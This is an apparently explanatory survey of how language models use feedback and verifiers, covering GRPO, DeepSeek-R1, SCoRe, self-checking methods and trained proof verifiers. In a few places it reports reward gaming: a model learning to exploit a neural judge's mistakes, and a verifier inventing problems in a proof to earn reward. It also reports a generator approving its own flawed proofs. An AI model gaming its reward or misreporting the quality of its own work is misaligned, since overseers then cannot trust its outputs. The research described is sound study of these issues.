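| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

An explanation from a critic without access to the requirements helped no more than a fresh attempt. The benefit came from the information in the critique, so a deployed system gains from explained feedback only if its critic has information that the generator lacks.

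On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17–26 points higher with the bare verdict than with independent attempts, apparently because it could work out for itself why the code had failed. The verdict changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

Differences between the tasks can explain much of the conflict between these results. A model told only that its answer is wrong can rule out that answer and guess again. If each guess is right with probability p, the chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.2, ten attempts succeed 89% of the time, so explanations can add little. The Game of 24 is like this, at least for a model that varies its guesses, because many different expressions may work. When a model has a misconception like Scout's about the rectangle, it repeats its last guess and p is close to zero. With p = 0.01, ten attempts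 succeed less than 10% of the time, so the model needs an explanation and must also be able to follow it to a correct answer.

Detail in feedback helps most when it identifies something the model can change directly, such as the violated precondition in a Blocksworld plan. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on writing programs that solve the equations of physics. Three attempts with error messages raised its pass rate from 46.0% to 59.8% with one software library, and by 6 to 8 points with two others. The messages mainly helped it repair coding errors. They were much less useful when it had set up the mathematics wrongly, because the program then has no faulty line for a message to identify.

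### Whether newer models do better

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models used feedback far more fully than *Feedback Friction* had found. It graded 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, using a checklist of about ten items for each problem. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item. After each answer, the system told the model which items it had failed.

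| Model | First answer | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.5% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Claude 3.7 was also one of the solvers whose improvement levelled off in *Feedback Friction*, so the same model can appear to use feedback almost perfectly or poorly, depending on the feedback and the task. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, and an item can nearly state what the revision should contain. When the system gave feedback on only half the items, models fixed those and struggled with the others. GPT-5's result also shows that a model can give good first answers and still use feedback poorly, although a limit of 10,000 tokens per answer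 may have lowered its performance.

The study by Yen and colleagues is the closest to a replication on 2026 models. It compared seven models on 30 tasks with detailed instructions, giving them feedback on whether they had met each requirement. All seven succeeded on 93–100% of the tasks within five attempts, while independent attempts reached only 50–83%. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 50% even with critics that knew the requirements.

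Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled 842 revisions from instruction-following, specialist-knowledge and programming tasks. The models had addressed all the feedback in 44% of them, some of it in 34%, and none of it in 22%. A revision that addressed all the feedback could still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous answer had met. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the task description had left out, but the feedback included the name. Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen's output mentioned the mismatch on the fourth attempt, but its program kept the old name and failed on all five attempts.

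Programming contests show a similar difference between generations. In *A-ProS* (2026), three rounds of feedback on problems from the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, raised the number GPT-5 solved from 39 to between 85 and 90, and the number GPT-4 solved from 15 to between 31 and 38. The paper's totals imply 167 problems, so GPT-5 fixed 36–40% of its initial failures and GPT-4 fixed 11–15%. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5 being more likely to succeed on any fresh attempt. The paper instead concludes that weaker models benefit disproportionately, because GPT-4's gains were sometimes larger relative to its starting total.

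Newer models can still fail to use correct feedback. In *A²utoLPBench* (2026), a critic objected that GPT-5.4's plan for a diet problem relied on rice alone to meet every nutritional requirement, although rice supplies only a limited amount of protein. GPT-5.4 didn't act on the objection. Its overall score fell from 15.1% to 13.2% with the critic, possibly a difference of one problem, while stronger solvers improved with the same feedback loop.

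The effect has therefore fallen to almost nothing for the strongest models when the feedback identifies a requirement they know how to meet, but it remains large when fixing the error requires specialist reasoning. None of these studies reran the *Feedback Friction* tasks, so it is uncertain how much the original shortfalls on AIME and GPQA have shrunk.

Training can also help models use feedback more fully. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns improved the answers models gave after feedback, though it barely improved their first answers. Another approach is to train on examples that contain a task, a critique and the corrected answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained this way may also learn to follow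 wrong critiques. With an unreliable critic, that would lower accuracy because the models would give up some right answers.

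## Training with a verifier so that none is needed at inference

An external feedback loop needs its verifier every time someone uses the system, but RLVR needs one only during training. Training can legitimately use answer keys, because a training question can come with its answer.

### How reinforcement learning uses the verdicts

RLVR repeats a short cycle:

1. Give the model a question and sample several answers.
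2. Check each answer automatically, and give it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the group.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

A common way to make the comparison is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward rᵢ and the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

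Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Game of 24 with 1, 1, 4 and 6, and one of them is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Result of the check | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1+4+6 | Makes 12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6/(1/4) | Leaves out a 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4×6×1×1 | Accepted | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6×4−1−1 | Makes 22 | 0 | −0.58 |

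The update raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the correct answer and lowers it for the tokens in the other three. The advantages add up to zero, so the one success counts as much as the three failures combined. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep any single batch of verdicts from changing the model too much.

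If a share p of the group is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). One right answer among 16 gets +3.87, so rare successes count heavily. But if the answers are all wrong or all right, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. A question that the model solves once in 100 attempts gives at least one right answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the lack of right answers on hard questions as a critical challenge for such methods. DAPO, a later refinement of GRPO, drops the questions on which no attempt succeeded, which saves computation but leaves the model no better at them.

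The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a derivation with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

STaR (2022) uses the verdicts more simply. In each round, the model writes solutions, and the developers train it to imitate those that reach the right answer. STaR also collects solutions that the model writes after receiving a hint (Lee, Oh and colleagues, *ReVISE*, 2025). From the four attempts above, STaR would keep only 4×6×1×1, whereas GRPO also makes the three failures less likely.

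### DeepSeek-R1

In the best-known published example, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) applied GRPO directly to a model that had only learned to continue text, and called the result R1-Zero. The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer. The model earned one reward for mathematics answers that matched the known answer or programs that passed tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers avoided using a neural network as the judge because the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

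Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with no checker at inference. A majority vote over several answers raised the score to 86.7%, so voting can add to the gains from training.

Answers grew much longer during training. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length. The model had evidently learned, among other things, to use more computation before it answered.

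R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, the developers added examples of readable reasoning, examples from other kinds of task, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded replies people would prefer. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so rule-based rewards alone could produce nearly all of the improvement in mathematics.

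Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, list this kind of training among the standard methods used after a model's initial training on text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, credit it with substantial progress in mathematics and programming, but add that even the most powerful models often can't reliably verify their own answers.

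### What the model absorbs from the verifier

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues compare RLVR with systems such as their own LLM-Modulo, which generates candidates and tests them at inference. RLVR runs the same tests in training, so the model learns to generate fewer candidates that would fail. The paper describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. It recalls a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part.

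This is a good explanation of why the finished model can do without the checker, but it doesn't imply that the model contains a copy of the checker. Learning to write 4×6×1×1 is different from learning to reject 6/(1/4) for leaving out a 1.

Chen and colleagues used RLVR to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, and then asked them to judge another model's solutions. The accuracy of these judgments rose from 45.6% before training to 46.0% after it for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. During training, the smallest model also got no better at judging its own answers to the problems it was trained on. Training with the verifier therefore made these models better at solving problems without reliably making them better at checking solutions. All three models are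 small, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

### Whether "wait, let me check" is a real check

Reasoning models often write as if they were checking their work. Partway through training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often, and in one equation problem it stopped mid-algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again. Finding out whether such passages correct anything requires comparing the answers before and after them.

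In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 replies from each model to mathematics problems and had another language model mark where each candidate answer appeared. People who reviewed a sample judged 94% of these marks to be correct. Everything after the first candidate answer counted as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

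The 2% figure understates how well reflection corrects errors, because many of the candidates were already right and couldn't be corrected. If 80% of first candidates are right, a rise of 3 points means reflection fixes at least 15% of the wrong ones. The method also misses any slip a model catches before its first candidate answer, since everything up to that point counts as ordinary reasoning. Accuracy rose for all eight models, which is better than many prompted reviews have managed.

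A second experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests another reason why text containing reflection is valuable in training. They fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suspect that repeated reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

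Kambhampati and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should read these traces as reasoning. They argue that an "aha" adds one token to the context and is no evidence of a sudden realization. They also argue that R1's training procedure encourages longer output by spreading the final reward evenly over all the tokens, so longer traces don't show that the model has learned to think harder. Their main evidence comes from small models that learned to solve mazes by imitating a standard search algorithm, whose steps a program can check. Valid steps and correct solutions were only loosely related. Models trained on steps from a different maze did as well as or better than models trained on the right steps. Reinforcement learning then improved their solutions, but their steps remained largely invalid.

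This is strong evidence that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument, but it doesn't show that the checks in a large model's trace never work. One way to test them is to introduce an error and see whether the model corrects it. Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had models continue from them. A model trained specifically to judge its own answers recovered far more often than the original model, while ordinary RLVR brought only a marginal improvement. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding the word "Wait" led models to fix many errors they had otherwise left alone, which also suggests that these checks can work.

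Models sometimes correct themselves this way, but most of their apparent checks repeat the answer they already had. A reader can't tell from the word "wait" whether a passage is a real check or a repetition.

### SCoRe: training a model to revise

RLVR rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to revise their answers. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a question, then is told that there might be an error and asked to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. The rewards in training are based on an answer key, but nothing outside the model judges its answers at inference.

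They first tried fine-tuning a model on examples of successful correction. They compared several versions of this approach, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the MATH problems. One followed STaR and kept the model's own transcripts in which it corrected a wrong first attempt. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with separately generated right answers to the same question. The correction and corruption rates below are calculated from the published totals for 500 test problems.

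| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Change in points | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine prompt | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| STaR, corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT, corrections only | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
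| Pair-SFT, with unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In the "corrections only" data, every example replaces a wrong answer. A model that imitates these examples may learn to change its answer without learning when to, as seems to have happened with STaR. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right made the model less likely to spoil right answers, but also less likely to fix wrong ones. With Pair-SFT, the model stopped doing either.

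Kumar and colleagues identify two problems. The first is distribution shift. The training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The same thing happened with programs. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, whereas the original model's had risen by 3.0.

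Generating new attempts throughout training solves the first problem, since the model always practises on its current mistakes. It doesn't solve the second problem, behavior collapse. A model can earn full reward on the training questions either by improving a poor first answer or by giving a good first answer and repeating it. The second strategy is easier to learn, and ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to it. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow.

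SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong penalty to keep the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. First attempts stay as flawed as before, so the model can earn more reward only by revising them better. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement to the second one's reward:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

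Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, preferably above 1. If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment showed no sign that the bonus encourages bad first attempts, even though a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right ones. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. The gain from revision was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus, and 2.2 without the first stage.

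SCoRe's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. This is the difference between the original model, which lost 11.2 points of accuracy when it revised its answers, and the trained model, which gained 4.4. Most of the improvement comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the 500 test problems, revision took the trained model from 300 right answers to 322, fixing 29 and breaking 7, whereas the original model had fixed 23 and broken 79.

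SCoRe's second attempt fixed 29 problems and lost 7. This net gain of 22 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is still a real success for intrinsic self-correction. It is less clear whether the gain justifies a second attempt. The same kind of training with only one attempt per question reached 61.8%. SCoRe's final score is 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems, but takes twice as many responses.

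SCoRe's performance against voting is a better argument for it. With 32 responses per problem, an ordinary majority vote gained 7.4 points. Using half of the responses for first attempts and half to revise them gained 10.5 points, although each revision also has to process the earlier attempt. Huang and colleagues had found that prompted debate did worse than voting with the same number of responses, so this is evidence that training can make revising answers more useful than generating more first attempts.

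The result was clearer on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where revision raised SCoRe's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Its first attempts were no better than the original model's 53.7%, so all of the improvement came from revising. Kumar and colleagues trained the model to revise only once, and further rounds might help less.

### Training models to judge their own answers

SCoRe does not require the model to state whether its first answer is right. Several later methods train this judgement directly, so that the model can identify its correct answers and leave them unchanged.

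In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to alternate between solving and checking in one reply, and to stop when a check concludes that the answer is correct. For each model, they built about 3,000 to 4,600 examples from its own failed attempts. In each example, every failed attempt is followed by a check that identifies it as wrong, and the last solution is correct. The model is not trained to produce the failed attempts, so it learns to detect its mistakes without learning to make them. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and, in one version, correct verdicts from the checks.

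By default, models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recognized 91% of right answers this way but only 57% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer without re-solving the problem, it recognized 83% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. Ma and colleagues chose the second method despite its lower overall accuracy, because a check that approves nearly everything can't prevent many errors.

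In the paper's headline result, training on about 3,100 examples raised this model's score on 500 MATH problems from 51.0% to 81.6%. But fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary long reasoning from a stronger model reached 80.2%, so very little of the 30-point rise came from learning to check and correct. Reinforcement learning brought the score to 84.4%. The model also fixed wrong answers more often and changed right answers to wrong ones less often, which is more direct evidence that self-correction had improved.

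ReVISE reduces the judgement to a choice between two markers that the model can produce after an answer, one that ends the reply and one that starts a revision. Training first teaches the model to prefer the right marker, then to follow the revision marker with a correct solution. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 28.1%, compared with 26.2% for a version of STaR. The gain is small and the model weak, but Lee and colleagues also tested replacing each revision with a fresh attempt that didn't use the earlier answer. The revisions did better, so the model was getting something from its first attempt beyond another chance to guess.

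The most surprising result comes from Chen and colleagues, who rewarded models only for judging their own answers. A rule-based checker labelled the answers, and each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. After 1,000 steps, the models solved problems about as well as models that had trained on solving for just as long:

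| Model | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens after training to judge as after training to solve, which Chen and colleagues attribute to fewer pointless checks. But on AIME 2025, one of the hardest sets, it scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve, so training to judge doesn't fully replace training to solve. These results, and the earlier finding that RLVR on solving did little to improve checking, suggest that developers who want a model to check its work should train it to check.

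### Revising well without knowing when to stop

Liu and colleagues point out that two models can be equally accurate on the first attempt but differ greatly at revising. Suppose both get 20% of questions right at first, and in each later round one fixes a wrong answer 5% of the time and the other 10%. If a sound verifier stops the process at the first right answer, their accuracy after four attempts is 31% and 42%. Ordinary RLVR measures only first-attempt accuracy, so it gives no reason to prefer the second model.

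REVES trains the revising step. The model tries to correct its own answers over several rounds, and the developers keep the transcripts that start with a wrong answer and end with a right one. They turn each intermediate answer into two exercises, one to revise it and one to judge it, and train the model on both with ordinary RLVR. If the model answers wrongly twice and then correctly, training on the whole transcript would also reward the two wrong answers. REVES uses them only as starting points for the exercises.

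The table shows how much the results still depend on a verifier at inference. It compares Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary RLVR and after REVES. The model gets up to four attempts, and either its own confidence or the answer key determines when it stops.

| Test | Training | First attempt | Stopping by own confidence | Stopping by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | RLVR | 17.9% | 18.7% | 21.4% |
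| AIME 2024 | REVES | 14.9% | 19.6% | 25.9% |
| AIME 2025 | RLVR | 10.4% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| AIME 2025 | REVES | 9.3% | 15.1% | 22.3% |
| MATH-500 | RLVR | 76.1% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| MATH-500 | REVES | 76.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |

With the answer key, REVES is ahead by 4.5 to 8.9 points. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.9 and 2.6 points on the two AIME sets, and on MATH-500 REVES does worse than ordinary RLVR and slightly worse than its own first attempt. The model has become better at producing a right answer in at least one of its attempts, but it often fails to identify which one is right. The judging exercises help with this. In a separate comparison on AIME 2025 without the key, training on revision alone reached 8.3%, and adding the judging exercises raised this to 15.8%.

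A model can benefit much more from its training when it has tests to run, as it often does in programming. With public test cases at inference and up to 32 attempts, the same Qwen model solved 29.5% of one set of LiveCodeBench problems after REVES and 23.0% after ordinary RLVR.

### No guarantee for a single answer

Training changes how often a model is right, but it doesn't check any particular answer. R1-Zero failed on more than a fifth of its attempts at the AIME problems. Even a model that is right 99.9% of the time gives about 1,000 wrong answers per million.

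A learned habit of checking doesn't change this, since the verdict comes from the same weights as the answer and can also be wrong. It may even make errors harder for users to notice. In an experiment reported by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who couldn't verify a model's answers were more likely to accept them, including the wrong ones, when they also saw the model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that trust should come from checking the solution, either by the user or by a separate verifier.

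### Transfer to tasks without a checker

RLVR needs questions whose answers a program can check, but people also want models to write, advise and plan. Its value for such work depends on how well the improvement transfers to tasks like these, and the evidence for transfer is weaker the more a task differs from those used in training.

Transfer to similar tasks is well supported. SCoRe trained on one set of programming problems and improved on another. After training only on mathematics and code, REVES beat ordinary RLVR on small Sudoku grids and on placing chess queens so that none attacks another, though a program was checking the attempts at inference. S²R trained only on mathematics, and Ma and colleagues then tested it on logic (FOLIO), predicting what programs do (CRUXEval), yes/no questions that need several steps (StrategyQA), and science and engineering questions (MMLU-Pro STEM):

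| Test | Original model | After S²R | Qwen's own instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 37.9% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| CRUXEval | 40.8% | 50.9% | 28.0% |
| StrategyQA | 61.1% | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro STEM | 46.0% | 50.0% | 44.7% |

Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that self-checking is a general skill. That may be right, but the original model had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer questions properly. On FOLIO, Qwen's own instruction-tuned version improved just as much without S²R. The comparison also lacks a model trained on ordinary long reasoning, even though such a model came close to S²R in mathematics. All four tests have definite answers, so they don't measure performance on tasks without them.

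DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 come closer to testing that. During the stage of reinforcement learning that concentrated on reasoning, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0% on AIME and from 66.1% to 70.7% on graduate-level science questions. Of two benchmarks that score replies to general requests by preference, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both improved much more in the final stage, which also included general requests and rewards for preferred replies. AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. So better reasoning brought little benefit on general requests until the developers trained for them directly.

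Guo and colleagues likewise expect the method to work on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but regard tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, as an open problem. For those tasks, they used examples written with human help and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

Transfer can also fail on problems that look easier than the training questions. Kambhampati and colleagues discuss a small model that had learned to solve complicated mazes. When they removed the walls, leaving the start and the goal in open space, the model failed, often after producing an extremely long series of search steps.

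## Training verifiers and training generators on their feedback

RLVR uses a verifier during training and drops it before release. An external feedback loop uses one at inference and leaves the generator's weights alone. Developers can also combine training with a feedback loop, in several ways:

| Method | Which weights change | When they change | Verifier at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier training | The verifier's | Before release | Needed |
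| Training in the loop | The generator's | Before release | Optional |
| Test-time training | The generator's | While it works on a problem | Usually needed |

A single system can use more than one of these methods.

### Teaching a verifier to explain errors

An answer key makes it easy to train a verifier to judge answers, because it shows which ones are wrong. Training the verifier to explain mistakes is harder, because no key lists the mistakes a particular model will make. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get the explanations from the model itself. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution may find it when given the correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two.

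In self-trained verification, the same model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives a problem and the generator's attempt, then writes a verdict and an explanation. The teacher also has the reference solution in its context. At each point in the student's text, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts. The trained verifier works without reference solutions.

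The student learns from text it wrote itself, much as SCoRe trains a model on its own current mistakes. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained the verifier to imitate the teacher's explanations, it did not improve. The method also depends on the reference solution being helpful, which isn't guaranteed. Srivatsa and colleagues had found that a reference solution raised GPT-4o's success at locating students' mistakes by only 4 to 9 points.

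The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both generator and verifier. Wu and Raghunathan chose mathematics problems that this model rarely or never solved. It solved "hard" problems in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts and never solved the "hardest" ones. Each set had about 150 test problems. For up to 20 rounds, the generator revised its latest solution each time the verifier rejected it.

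In one problem, a sequence runs 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every term after that is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The generator assumed the limit was the average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The limit is actually 1347, because the later terms among those 2020 carry more weight. The untrained verifier accepted the generator's answer, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. The trained verifier's explanations could still be muddled. On a problem about a slow watch, it called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then calculated the correct time as 140 hours.

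Wu and Raghunathan repeated the experiment on science questions from a benchmark called SciKnowEval, again selecting those that Qwen3-8B found difficult.

| System | Hardest mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | – | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
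| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 2.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | – | – | 8.0% | 23.6% |

On mathematics, training the verifier roughly doubled final accuracy on the hardest problems and raised it by a third on the hard ones. The gains in science were much larger, but better verdicts may account for much of them because SciKnowEval includes multiple-choice questions. On these, a verifier that reliably rejects wrong options can lead the generator to the right one by elimination. The comparison with the larger models also favors Qwen3-8B, which could revise its answer up to 20 times with a verifier trained on similar questions, while the larger models answered once.

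To test whether the explanations had also improved, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the accompanying text. The untrained verifier's explanations raised accuracy on hard mathematics by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2 points. Training on verdicts alone had helped only slightly.

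The verifier can be smaller than the generator. Qwen3-8B reached 26.4% on hard mathematics with a trained verifier of 4 billion parameters, only a point less than with a trained verifier of its own size.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator with the verifier's help, a method they call verifier-in-the-loop training. They started from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RLVR until it stopped improving. In each episode, the generator attempted a problem, received feedback from the trained verifier, and revised its solution over several rounds. It earned a reward if its last answer matched the answer key. The verifier's weights stayed fixed.

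The generator's first attempts improved, even though the reward doesn't depend on them and the generator could have learned to write poor drafts and rely on the verifier to correct them. With no verifier at inference, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Using the same additional compute for more RLVR brought no gain. With the verifier present, the generator reached 27.3% on the hardest problems by the final round, compared with 16.1% for the generator given more RLVR.

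An ablation, in which the experimenters removed or replaced parts of the method, shows where the improvement came from. These figures cover both sets of mathematics problems:

| Further training after RLVR | Uses reference solutions | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the model criticizing itself | No | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | Yes | 29.1% | 38.5% |
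| In the loop, with the trained verifier | Yes | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Training in the loop without a trained verifier or any reference solutions still produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of the improvement that remains when the verifier is removed comes from practice at revising. The trained verifier mattered more when the loop ran at inference, where it added 3.9 points. Even the self-criticizing version needed an answer key, because its reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

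First attempts probably improved because the loop lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve in one attempt. Ordinary RLVR stalls when every attempt at a question fails, but in the loop a few successful revisions are enough for training to continue. The benefit may not be general, however. When Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models over several turns with feedback, the models' first answers barely improved.

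Training also affected whether a model did better by revising its answers or by resampling. With the same number of attempts, revising worked better for the original Qwen3-8B and the version trained in the loop, but resampling worked better for the version trained only with RLVR. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to RLVR rewarding only first attempts, so that the model never learned to use feedback. This gives developers who plan to run a model in a feedback loop a reason to train it in one.

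The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and training the verifier required reference solutions. All the questions were in mathematics or science and had answers that a program could compare with a key. Wu and Raghunathan leave larger models, programming and open-ended reasoning as open questions. Related methods have addressed some of these limits separately.

### Proofs that no answer key can grade

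When DeepSeek's researchers trained R1, they avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning. But no simple rule can grade a proof written in ordinary language, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a language model, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, to grade proofs.

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score, and it received a larger reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score. However, it could still get full reward for a bad proof by predicting the right score while listing problems that didn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems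 exist and justify the score.

After the verifier trained with this check, the average quality rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

The proof generator then trained on the verifier's scores. Without special training, it tended to approve its own proofs even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. The researchers therefore had it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

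reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second term is high only if the model predicts its proof's score accurately and gives valid reasons. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the model recognizes it as worthless, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

As the generator improved, it made subtler errors that the verifier might miss in a single reading. To label these proofs, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling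 entirely.

At inference, the finished model wrote and checked its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs.

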